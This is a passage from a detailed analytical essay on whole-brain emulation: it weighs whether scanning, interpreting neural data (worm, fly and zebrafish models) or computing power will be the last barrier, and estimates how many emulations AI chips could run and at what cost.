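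The traced wiring diagram would fit into a few petabytes and cost very little to store. But a laboratory that kept only the diagram would be throwing away the images before anyone knew which details mattered.

Storing preserved brains avoids that choice. Technicians could leave the tissue uncut until neuroscientists knew which proteins to look for, provided preservation had kept those proteins intact. Eon's website, *Upload the Human*, says its co-founder Aurelia Song invented the first validated method of preserving brains and won both of the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes. This is the company's own account, and a prize for preservation can't show that a brain retains everything an emulation would need.

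E11 Bio's barcodes would be unavailable for most of these brains. Living neurons have to make them, so the virus would have to reach the brain before death. Brains preserved without it would need another tracing method.

Preserved brains would give a project plenty of potential templates when interpretation succeeded, but the project would still have to scan them. Once built, the memo's 16,000 microscopes would take about a year to scan each brain. Finished scans could become emulations within days, so they would make the arrival far more sudden than preserved brains would.

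## Is interpretation likely to finish last?

Stored scans could become emulations within days only if someone already knew how to turn them into working models. Nobody has done this even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, forty years after biologists published its wiring diagram. A lack of computing power isn't the reason, since Schons estimates that one chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has.

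Work on the worm suggests that interpretation could lag decades behind both scanning and computing. But the worm's neural activity is hard to record, and few people have ever worked on emulating it, so the forty-year delay may be a poor guide to larger brains.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome doesn't show how strong the signal is at each synapse, how that strength changes as the animal learns, or what the circuit would do if the brain released octopamine, a chemical that alters the activity of whole circuits in insects. Even the fruit fly's map has these gaps, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

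Neurons also respond differently from one another, depending on their firing thresholds, how much charge their membranes can store and the shape of their branches. Electron microscopes show the branches but not the electrical properties. A researcher who is trying to simulate the worm writes in a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk that a neuron's threshold shifts as the animal learns, so a correct measurement may become outdated.

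Some signals travel between neurons outside the wiring. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, which can drift between neurons that share no synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, testing 23,433 pairs in all. The signals often took routes other than those expected from the anatomy, because neurons were also communicating outside their synapses.

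### Watching neurons and stimulating them

Researchers could try to work out the missing numbers by recording a living brain and adjusting the model until it produces the same activity. But many different sets of numbers can fit the same recording.

The neuron in the earlier example fires when its inputs add up to 1, with 0.6 from A, 0.5 from B and −0.4 from C. If A and B always fire together during a recording, their total is 1.1, so the neuron fires unless C also fires and brings the total down to 0.7. A model with 1.05 from A and 0.05 from B would give exactly the same totals. A longer recording wouldn't reveal which model was right unless the animal happened to do something that made A fire without B.

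An experimenter can tell the two models apart at once by making A fire alone. The neuron should stay silent if the first model is right and fire if the second is. Researchers run such tests with *optogenetics*, which uses added genes to make chosen neurons respond to light.

Switching neurons off also helps. Cowley and colleagues (2024) silenced 23 types of visual neuron in male flies, one type at a time, and filmed 459 pairs of flies during courtship. They trained a model on the films, switching off the matching unit whenever a fly had a silenced type. They gave the model no recordings of neurons, yet its units' activity had a 35% correlation with the activity of the real cells. That is far from an emulation, but it is a lot to learn about neurons from films of behaviour.

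Testing every pair of neurons becomes impossible in larger brains. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs. Only about 0.01% of these, or two million pairs, share a synapse, so Pospisil and colleagues (2024) proposed using the connectome to choose which pairs to test. This shortcut assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other. Randi's experiment casts doubt on that assumption, at least for worms.

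### Forty years of the worm

People have tried to simulate the worm since the early 1990s. In 2004, a team at Hiroshima University built a virtual worm that responded to pokes on the head. According to Asterisk, the team didn't know the electrical properties of the connections, so it used machine learning to find values that made the worm react correctly. As with A and B, those values may not have been the real ones.

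OpenWorm began in 2011, at about the same time as David Dalrymple's project Nemaload, which would have used optogenetics to stimulate living worms thousands of times. Dalrymple wrote that year that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. He gave up the project in 2012, when the tools were still immature.

The most complete worm model so far is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it covers 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into tiny compartments with 14 types of ion channel. Zhao's team checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones and estimated the rest by grouping similar cells. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's pattern of activity resembled recordings from living worms. The network controls a virtual body with 96 muscles, which zigzags towards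 a chemical as a real worm does.

The resemblance in brain activity is weak evidence that the synapses are right, because the team chose the synapses to produce that resemblance. The zigzagging is a better test, though it covers only one behaviour. OpenWorm's own model reproduces basic movement, but it can't yet learn or follow chemicals and temperatures as a real worm does.

Researchers give several reasons for the slow progress. Schons stresses how hard it is to record a worm. As it crawls, its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and the best recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons. If movement is the main problem, some larger animals should be easier to record. Experimenters can hold a young zebrafish's head still in gel, leave its tail free and record most of its brain. But according to Asterisk, light penetrates only about 0.75 millimetres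 into brain tissue, so most of a mouse or human brain is out of reach.

Another reason is a lack of money and coordination. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, said in 2021 that the field needed something like an "Allen Institute for *C. elegans* research", a reference to the large brain-research institute in Seattle. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating every neuron in the worm to find out how each responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. They hadn't published a budget when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report. If money is the main problem, a determined funder could speed up work on the worm considerably. Money alone wouldn't be enough for a mouse, because nobody has a method for stimulating and recording all 70 million of its neurons.

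Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the worm, thinks the wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, he proposes adding the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. None of the worm models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides. If Deng is right, larger brains will need molecular labels too, which would delay scanning as well as interpretation.

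However, the worm's neural activity may be unusually hard to infer from its wiring. Many of its neurons send graded signals instead of the all-or-nothing spikes common in larger brains, and it relies heavily on signals outside synapses. Even two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40–50% of their synaptic connections, so researchers who combine one worm's wiring with another's activity may be pairing data that don't match. It is hard to tell which of these matters most, because nobody has yet collected the wiring, the molecules and complete recordings from the same worm.

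### A fly that tastes sugar

The best-known model of the fruit fly's brain makes much simpler assumptions than BAAIWorm. Shiu and colleagues (2024) took about 127,400 neurons from the female fly's connectome and gave them all the same threshold and electrical properties. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires and resets when it reaches the threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

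$$w_{ij} = W \, s_j \, n_{ij}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses, $s_j$ is +1 if neuron $j$ excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them, and $W$ is a single number for the whole brain. Another program guessed from the electron micrographs which chemical each neuron releases, and this determined the sign.

The team had to fit only $W$. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, or feeding tube, fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then used the model to predict which other neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and what activating or silencing them would do. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. Shiu co-wrote that report, so it isn't an independent assessment, but the predictions were specific and experiments on real flies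 could have proved them wrong.

The result shows that wiring can reveal a good deal about some circuits even when nearly all the cell properties are guesses. But the 91% figure doesn't measure how close the model is to emulating a fly. Feeding and grooming are well-studied reflexes with fairly direct paths from sensation to movement. The model's neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also leaves out direct electrical links between neurons and most effects of chemicals such as dopamine, and it can't learn.

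In March 2026, Eon Systems said it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking, cleaning its head, turning towards a smell and eating. A few days later, in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress" and acknowledged that it had built on other groups' connectome and brain models.

The brain model came from a scan that didn't include the nerve cord, which contains the neurons that drive the legs. *Un experimento revolucionario*, an article in the Mexican newspaper Cuarto Poder, explains that Eon therefore linked signals from the brain model to movement patterns in an existing model of the body. The brain model might determine when the fly walks, but the steps come from the body model. The newspaper also says that the system reproduced behaviour with 91% accuracy. Shiu's predictions, which tested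 a brain model without a body, had the same accuracy, so the figure probably doesn't measure how well Eon's fly behaves.

Carboncopies responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests before anyone claims to have emulated a brain. The need became more obvious in September, when Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced the map of the male fly, which does include the nerve cord. People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer who made a fly play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said the system had been overtrained on one piece of music and didn't work on others. The system hardly used what the fly saw.

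Researchers are also testing the new maps more carefully. Judging by its title, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports some behaviour without any training, which would be better evidence than a video of a trained system. If engineers add a layer between brain and body and train it until the fly performs well, that layer may produce most of the behaviour, rather than the connectome. *The cyborg fly* (2026), which combines fly connectomes with models of the body, has the more cautious subtitle "reflexes survive engineered actuators, coordination needs stand-ins".

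### Predicting a fish's brain activity

Researchers have excellent recordings of the larval zebrafish's brain activity but no finished connectome. ZAPBench, a public test that Lueckmann and colleagues released in 2025, contains two hours of activity from more than 70,000 of one fish's roughly 100,000 neurons. The fish watched moving patterns and flashes of light with its head fixed in place, while sensors on its motor nerves detected when it tried to swim. A model must predict thirty seconds of activity from the preceding ten.

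Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on the raw video of the brain, without giving it any information about neurons or wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the network beat models of individual neurons when both were given a short stretch of past activity, but not when they were given a longer one. Accurate prediction remains difficult for both approaches. Training first on two other fish didn't help, although one failed attempt isn't enough to judge whether knowledge will transfer between animals in general.

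Even a model with a perfect score would fall some way short of an emulation. The microscope took about one picture a second, but some of the fish's neurons can fire 40 or 50 times a second. The network also has no body, and it doesn't model how what the fish sees affects its brain. ZAPBench is still valuable because it gives all researchers the same target, and because the connectome of the same fish should follow. Researchers will then be able to test directly how much the wiring improves the predictions.

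A different group, Liu and colleagues (2024), has already built a virtual fish with a body. Their model, simZFish, reproduces the reflex that keeps a fish in place when its surroundings seem to move. A robot with the same controller held its position in flowing water using only its cameras. But the controller is a simplified version of one circuit, in which each unit represents many neurons.

| | BAAIWorm | Shiu's fly model | ZAPBench video model |
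|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 136 of 302 | About 127,400 | More than 70,000 recorded |
| Uses a wiring diagram | Yes | Yes | No |
| Numbers fitted to data | Many synapse properties | One | The whole network |
| Main test | Zigzagging towards a chemical | Feeding and grooming circuits | The next 30 seconds of brain activity |
| Body | Yes | No | No |

### Learning is harder than firing

None of these models would form lasting memories. They reproduce what neurons do over milliseconds or seconds, which is the part of interpretation that researchers understand best. Modellers still use the equations for the electrical spike that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952, based on experiments on a squid's giant nerve fibre. Neuroscientists disagree about how many compartments a model neuron needs, but they can settle this by stimulating a neuron and comparing its response with the model's.

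Synapses also change temporarily with repeated use. A synapse that has just released much of its chemical supply has less left for the next signal and recovers over the following seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues say that simple models fit these short-term changes well.

The changes that store memories last for hours, days or longer. The usual rule for modelling these changes, based on which of two neurons fires first, can't explain why they also depend on how often the neurons fire and whether they fire in bursts. More elaborate rules cover some of these cases, but none describes how a brain grows new synapses and removes old ones, which can take weeks, or how sleep and hormones affect the process.

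The data that would settle the matter are hard to collect. Electron and expansion microscopes need dead tissue, so they can show each synapse only once. Comparing scans of a trained mouse and an untrained one doesn't isolate the effects of training, because some of the differences existed beforehand. Other microscopes can follow some synapses in living tissue, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that reliably tracking changes in the brain's structure is still largely beyond the field. Electrodes can measure the same synapse repeatedly in a slice of brain, but a slice no longer receives its normal inputs.

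Small mistakes in the learning rules could also stay hidden for a long time. If a model wrongly strengthens a synapse by 0.1% every hour, the synapse is only 2.4% too strong after a day, which a test might easily miss. After a year it is more than 6,000 times too strong. A living brain has ways of correcting such drift, but the model will have them only if somebody has understood them and put them in. Testing whether an emulation stays sane for a year might take a year, unless it can run faster than real time.

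The best reason to expect interpretation to finish last is that an emulated engineer has to be able to learn in order to start a new job. A scan and a good model of firing might be enough for an emulation that only has to hold a short conversation.

### Is data the main barrier?

Zanichelli and colleagues think the fundamental limit on brain models is a lack of data. They don't deny that hardware and algorithms matter, but computers can already run models of small brains. Researchers also have plenty of equations to choose from, but lack the measurements that would show which equations and parameter values are right. The most useful data would combine wiring, molecules and activity from the same animal. Such datasets are extremely rare, and Schons says the zebrafish dataset has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

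For small animals, more data would probably help by a fairly predictable amount. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. With one kind of network, the error fell by a factor of about 1.57 each time the amount of data doubled. Predicting about two minutes of activity would require roughly 30 times as much data, or recordings from about 8,400 worms.

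A typical recording session lasts about 16 minutes, so recording 8,400 worms would take around 2,200 hours, or three months of continuous work on one microscope. A small institute could do it in a year or two. Two minutes of predicted activity isn't an emulation, and longer predictions might need far more data. Still, the short recording time supports the view that emulating the worm has been neglected as well as difficult.

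The same approach won't work for humans. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements a second, by Schons's calculation. That is almost a million times more than the largest optical recordings, in mice, which cover about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Experimenters also use procedures on mice that surgeons can't use on people.

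Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect recording in large brains to lag behind mapping for the foreseeable future. If they are right, a laboratory might one day have a complete map of a human brain but recordings from only a tiny fraction of its neurons. It would have to infer the behaviour of the rest from their structure and molecules.

### The case for a few shared rules

Such inference might be easier than it sounds. According to Schons, even a fairly simple model neuron can have 10,000 adjustable numbers, which would mean nearly $10^{15}$ for a human brain, and more detailed models often have millions per neuron. Nobody will ever measure them one by one. But people build their neurons from nearly the same genes, and neurons of the same type behave similarly. Most of what makes one person's brain different from another's may be visible in the scan. Interpretation would then mean finding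 a function $g$ such that

$$\text{behaviour of a neuron} = g(\text{its type, shape, synapses and molecules})$$

Researchers could learn $g$ from animals in which they can measure both its inputs and its outputs, then apply it to a human scan. Machine learning is good at finding functions like this when given enough examples.

Some evidence suggests that interpretation could work. Holler and colleagues (2021) measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope and found that larger ones were reliably stronger. Researchers using LICONN, the expansion method that can trace neurons with light, trained a program to predict where certain synaptic proteins were from the structure alone. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) used the wiring of part of one zebrafish's brainstem to predict how strongly different groups of neurons respond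 to eye position, and the predictions matched recordings from 20 other fish.

In the most striking example, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of the fly's visual system, giving all neurons of the same type the same settings. They adjusted these settings until the network could detect motion in clips from an animated film. The model neurons then responded to light, dark and direction of motion much as real ones do. When the researchers scrambled the wiring or the signs of the synapses, the network performed much worse.

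The method worked because the researchers knew that this part of the brain detects motion and could train the network to do it. In the McGovern Institute's article, the neuroscientist Ila Fiete says the difficulty will be extending such methods to a whole brain, since nobody knows exactly what most of its circuits do. Schons calls inference from structure "speculative" and surprisingly underexplored. He thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show how much data such inference needs.

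A function learned in small animals also may not apply to people, because human brains contain cell types that flies and fish don't have. Neuroscientists could fill some of the gaps by measuring single neurons and synapses in mice and in living human tissue that surgeons have removed. This should work reasonably well for firing but less well for learning, because the human tissue doesn't survive long enough to show how a memory changes over months.

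The case for optimism therefore seems fairly strong for the rules of firing but much weaker for the rules of learning. A few shared rules may govern both, but researchers still need to observe the slow changes involved in learning before a machine can infer the rules from them.

### One insight or many measurements?

The evidence so far suggests that interpretation will improve gradually, rather than stay stuck for decades until a single missing idea solves it in a week. Worm predictions improve steadily with more data, and the fly models work for some circuits before others. Learning probably involves several processes in many types of cell, all of which researchers will have to measure. AI could help design the experiments and analyse the results, but Schons doubts that it will speed up the whole process as much as people expect, because the experiments use living tissue and many have to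 happen one after another.

Even if the parts improve steadily, the whole could start working fairly suddenly. Suppose an emulation behaves normally only if 100 parts of the model all work, and that each part works or fails independently of the others.

| Chance that each part works | Chance that all 100 work |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

The parts would improve gradually from 95% to 99.9%, but there would be little sign of a working emulation until near the end. Real brains can tolerate a lot of damage, so the curve is probably less steep. However, people depend on several systems at once, and a model with excellent vision and language would still be of little use as a worker if its memory failed daily.

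Even a sudden success might not be obvious at first. Jeffrey Brown, another doctoral student in the McGovern Institute's article, says that scientists don't agree on what would count as good enough. Zador and colleagues (2023) suggested testing whether a virtual animal behaves like a real one in unfamiliar surroundings. Researchers would also have to check that a human emulation kept behaving normally for months. Specialists would therefore probably have years of warning as animal models improved, then a shorter period in which a human emulation went from unreliable to useful.

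Schons expects convincing models of a fly or fish brain in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s, though he says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. A May 2026 article from the Allen Institute gives the same estimate for flies and fish and puts a human emulation a few decades away, but it isn't a separate forecast because it is about the report Schons led. He expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain assembled from many people's data. It might not have any particular person's memories or skills, so copying it might not produce a thousand trained engineers.

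Researchers have been too optimistic before, as Dalrymple was about the worm. Based on technical difficulty alone, interpretation seems more likely than scanning to finish last, mainly because more microscopes can speed up a scan but can't make a memory form any faster. Scanning might still finish last if funders wait for a working mouse emulation before paying for a human scan.

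## Is computing power likely to finish last, and how many emulations could run on arrival?

If the first human emulation comes in the late 2040s, as Schons thinks possible, engineers have about twenty more years to build a computer for it. Whether they need that long depends mainly on how detailed the emulation must be. For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the memory and operations per second a human emulation would need to run in real time. They also calculated when a given budget would buy enough processing power, using a fast price trend for supercomputers and a slower one for ordinary computers. Each range of dates below starts with the date from the fast trend and ends with the date from the slow one.

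| Level of detail | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Affordable for $1 billion | Affordable for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spiking units | 8,000 | $10^{18}$ | 2008–2023 | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical compartments | 10,000 | $10^{22}$ | 2022–2049 | 2033–2068 |
| Small chemicals | $10^{6}$ | $10^{25}$ | 2033–2068 | 2044–2087 |
| Proteins | $10^{7}$ | $10^{26}$ | 2037–2074 | 2048–2093 |
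| States of protein complexes | $10^{8}$ | $10^{27}$ | 2041–2081 | 2052–2100 |
| Single molecules | $3\times10^{14}$ | $10^{43}$ | 2100–2182 | 2111–2201 |

The fast trend was far too optimistic. It implied that a million dollars would buy $10^{18}$ operations a second in 2019. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the American supercomputer El Capitan reached $1.74\times10^{18}$ in 2024, and that such machines typically cost about $600 million. That is roughly $350 million for $10^{18}$ operations a second. The slow trend implied about $650 million for 2024, so the later date in each range deserves more weight.

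The row for electrical compartments is also less settled than it looks. Zanichelli and colleagues analysed two human-scale models, one with the simplest spiking neurons and one with five compartments per neuron and synapses that weaken with use and then recover. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition calculates the second model's total computation from their published data. The 86 billion neurons need about $3\times10^{17}$ operations a second and the 170 trillion synapses about $1.4\times10^{19}$, so synapses account for 98% of the computation.

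That total is about 700 times lower than Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for the same level, mostly because they allowed $10^{15}$ compartments, or roughly 10,000 per neuron, while the newer model has five per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues say that highly detailed models could require hundreds per neuron.

### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

The memo measures computing power in H100s, an AI chip sold by Nvidia. It puts an H100 at 67 trillion operations a second when running brain models. The chip is far faster when running AI, but its fastest circuits only handle dense grids of numbers, and the connections between neurons are sparse and irregular. The five-compartment model would need about 209,000 H100s for the arithmetic alone.

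Fetching the data would take many more. The simplest program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, whether or not anything has happened there. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, the chips have to read

$$(1.7\times10^{14}) \times 16 \times 10^{4} \approx 2.7\times10^{19} \text{ bytes per second}$$

An H100 can read about three trillion bytes a second from its memory, so this would require nine million of them. According to the memo, careful placement of the data could reduce the number to between 400,000 and a million.

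Nearly all of this reading is wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so a typical synapse receives no signal in more than 99.9% of the updates. An *event-driven* program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating in one step how far the synapse has recovered since the last signal. This takes about 100 operations per signal, compared with 80,000 operations a second for constant updating. At one signal a second, the computation for synapses falls 800-fold.

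According to the memo, the whole simulation would need only 10 to 50 times less computing, because the program would still have to update the neurons' voltages continuously and deliver signals between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect large savings, but warn that these shrink when neurons are densely connected and fire often. Few of the programs neuroscientists use can work this way yet.

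Once the program skips idle synapses, the number of chips depends mostly on memory. An idle synapse still takes up fast memory because a signal might arrive at any moment. The memo also adds the variables needed for long-term learning, which Zanichelli and colleagues left out of both their models. This brings the total to about 3.5 petabytes (3,500 terabytes), even with numbers stored at lower precision. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation needs about 40,000 chips.

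The memo's central estimate of 20,000 assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses, and its lowest estimate of 10,000 assumes that they can delete even more. Nobody has checked whether a biologically detailed model would still work properly without those synapses, so 20,000 is somewhat optimistic.

Schons also arrives at 20,000 chips, but for a human model made of the simplest possible neurons. The agreement is partly a coincidence. His model needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about $10^{19}$ operations a second, so each chip would need to do 500 trillion operations a second, over seven times what the memo assumes for an H100. The memo reaches 20,000 chips with more complex neurons by skipping idle synapses and deleting weak ones. Both estimates require similar amounts of memory because storing the synapses takes most of it in each.

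Memory and the links between chips have improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years over the past two decades, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and link speed 1.4-fold. El Capitan does about 42,400 times as many operations a second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory. Its 5.4 petabytes would still be enough for the memo's full model, including the weak synapses.

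### Human-scale simulations so far

A computer with enough memory to hold a brain emulation may still be too slow to run it in real time. In 2024, Lu and colleagues at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors, the kind of chip that also runs AI. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired, so five minutes of brain activity took up to about ten hours. Schons says it was slow mainly because the processors spent much of their time waiting for signals from one another.

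The model had roughly 600 synapses per neuron, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. But its neurons fired 7 to 30 times a second, and recordings from people often average 0.5 to 4. These two errors roughly cancel, so the run was a fairly realistic test of communication. At 7 firings a second, the model delivered about 335 trillion signals for each second of brain activity. A brain with 170 trillion synapses and neurons firing twice a second would deliver about 340 trillion.

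It was much less realistic as a model of a brain. The team estimated the wiring from scans of one author's brain, in which each data point covered a cube three millimetres wide. They then adjusted the model to fit brain-scan data, after which its activity had a correlation of 0.75 with the real data across the cortex. But the scanner averages over huge numbers of neurons, so its data can't show whether individual neurons in the model are behaving correctly.

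Larger and more detailed simulations are following. In 2021, a Japanese team needed 82,944 processors to simulate a cerebellum of 68 billion neurons, and it ran 578 times slower than real time. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a whole-brain simulator for the LineShine supercomputer on the scale of 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many as the Fudan model had. It also cites a mouse cortex simulation on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer that used more than 145,000 processors for nine million detailed neurons and only 26 billion synapses, which gives some idea of how much computing power biological detail requires.

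### Enough chips for hundreds of emulations

The world has bought many AI chips since the Fudan run, and the memo puts the stock at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 18 million H100s. At 20,000 chips per emulation, that stock could run 900 emulations in real time, and one per cent of it could run nine.

The 18 million comes from a forecast, but later counts are close to it. In January 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a total of more than 15 million in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, based on company reports and sales estimates. By May, the stock was around 20 million, having tripled during 2025, according to Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach about 38 million by the end of 2026, close to the memo's forecast of 40 million.

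The original forecast, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, projects that the stock will grow to 100 million by December 2027. The table shows how many emulations each total could support if every chip ran one.

| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | At 40,000 per emulation | At 20,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, January 2026 | 15 million | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| The memo, end of 2025 | 18 million | 450 | 900 | 1,800 |
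| Epoch, May 2026 | 20 million | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Forecast for December 2027 | 100 million | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

These counts may be off because AI 2027 defines an H100-equivalent by processing speed, while the memo's estimate depends on memory. A chip with three times the speed of an H100 and twice the memory counts as three H100s, although it could hold only twice as many synapses. The error could also go the other way. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, 3.6 times as much as an H100, so about 12,000 of them could hold the full 3.5 petabytes.

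Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a finished emulation existed and DeepMind stopped all its other work, it could run 50 to 125 copies at 20,000 chips each.

### The price of an hour's work

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so an emulation that needs 20,000 of them costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The memo puts the cost of a senior knowledge worker at $200 an hour, so an employer could hire 200 such workers for the cost of running one emulation.

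Buying the chips wouldn't make much difference to an ordinary employer. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, they would cost $600 million, so a million dollars would buy about a six-hundredth of the machine, an overshoot of roughly 0.002. But the limit in Sandberg's simulation is a billion dollars, and by that standard computing power is already sufficient if five compartments per neuron are enough.

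Even if the chips were free, the electricity to run an emulation would cost more than a human worker. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports Epoch's estimate that these chips together draw over 10 gigawatts. One emulation's share would be about 13 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. At an assumed eight cents per kilowatt-hour, that power would cost about $1,000 an hour, so emulations can't become competitive unless chips also use much less energy.

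How long the 200-fold gap lasts depends on how quickly prices fall. If the cost of running an emulation halves every $d$ years, the gap closes after

$$t = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{40{,}000}{200}\right) \approx 7.6\,d \text{ years}$$

The table applies this to several rates. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the price trends in 2008. The last two rows assume that chip prices stay the same and that the cost of an emulation falls only as fast as memory or links have been getting faster.

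| Trend | Halving time (years) | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of supercomputer processing | 1.1 | 9 | 2035 |
| Price of memory | 1.4 | 11 | 2037 |
| Price of ordinary computers' processing | 1.9 | 15 | 2041 |
| Rate assumed in earlier examples | 2.5 | 19 | 2045 |
| Speed of memory | 2.9 | 23 | 2049 |
| Speed of links between chips | 4.1 | 31 | 2057 |

The two middle dates, 2041 and 2045, seem the most reasonable. El Capitan has already fallen short of the supercomputer trend. The price of memory matters most if storage determines the number of chips, but the 2008 trend for memory may also be too fast. The 540-fold growth from the Earth Simulator to El Capitan is a doubling every 2.2 years. If the two machines cost about the same, that rate would close the gap in 17 years. The dates at the bottom of the table would apply if chips still spent most of their time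 waiting for data, as they did in the Fudan run.

On the two middle trends, computing would be ready a few years before Schons's late-2040s date, even by the strict standard that an emulation cost no more than a skilled worker. In 2048, an hour of emulation would cost about $15 if prices halved every 1.9 years and about $90 if they halved every 2.5. Employers would find emulations attractive at those prices, but a million dollars would buy far fewer than the billions of emulations in the tail of Sandberg's simulation.

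Schons thinks the first emulation could easily come 20 years later. If it did, and the price halved every 2.5 years, the price would fall by a further factor of 256, from $90 an hour to about 35 cents. The time interpretation takes therefore mostly determines whether an emulation is good value or almost free when it arrives.

The number of emulations that could run in 2048 also depends on spending. If annual spending on chips stays at its current level, the stock will grow only as fast as prices fall. The May 2026 stock could run 1,000 emulations. The 2048 stock could run about 450,000 if prices halve every 2.5 years, or roughly three million if they halve every 1.9 years. If owners gave up one per cent of their chips on the first day, between 4,500 and 30,000 emulations could run.

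More spending would raise these numbers, and a shortage of power might lower them. With today's chips, 450,000 emulations would draw about six terawatts, well over the world's present electricity output. The higher estimates therefore depend on engineers continuing to improve energy efficiency for another twenty years.

### Why more chips won't buy much more speed

Extra chips could run more copies, but they would do much less to make a single emulation think faster. The memo's model moves forward in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. In each step, every chip updates its own neurons, sends out their signals and waits for the others to finish. To run $N$ times faster than real time, the whole system has to finish each step in

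$$\frac{100}{N} \text{ microseconds}$$

With 20,000 chips, each one looks after about 4.3 million neurons and takes around 11 microseconds to update them.

| Speed | Time per step | Time left after updating neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 times real time | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 times real time | 10 microseconds | None |
| 100 times real time | 1 microsecond | None |

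The memo therefore puts the limit at about five times real time. At that speed, an hour of the emulation's work would cost $8,000 instead of $40,000, still 40 times what the human worker costs. At the middle rates in the price table, that smaller gap would close in about 10 to 13 years.

A richer project could spread the neurons over more chips, so that each had fewer to update. Ten times as many chips would cut the 11 microseconds to about one. But sending the signals wouldn't get ten times faster, and might get slower because more chips would have to communicate. If communication took 4 microseconds, each step would take about 5, and the emulation would run at 20 times real time. The project would have paid ten times as much for four times the speed, so Hanson's assumption that cost is proportional to speed would already have failed.

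When an emulation runs at a hundred times real time, each step lasts only about as long as a message and its reply take to cross the network. At the thousandfold speed in Salamon's arms race, each step would last a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so no cable could carry a signal across a large data centre within one step.

The memo's limit may be somewhat too strict, though. A signal in a real brain often takes several milliseconds to travel between distant regions. Chips simulating those regions could therefore exchange signals in batches, as long as each batch arrived before its signals would have arrived in the brain. An emulation might then run at well over five times real time, but each chip would still have to update its own neurons at every step. If the limit is roughly right, a project with a large surplus of computing power would run many copies at close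 to human speed, which would do little to speed up research in which each step depends on the one before.

### What other hardware could change

Chips designed for brain models could avoid some of these limits. *Neuromorphic* chips place memory next to the circuits that use it and do most of their work only when a signal arrives. The largest system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is Intel's Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these systems would provide enough neurons for a human brain, but 170 trillion synapses would require around 1,300. Hala Point's neurons are also simple, and the equations for electrical compartments are hard to adapt to such chips because the voltages change continuously.

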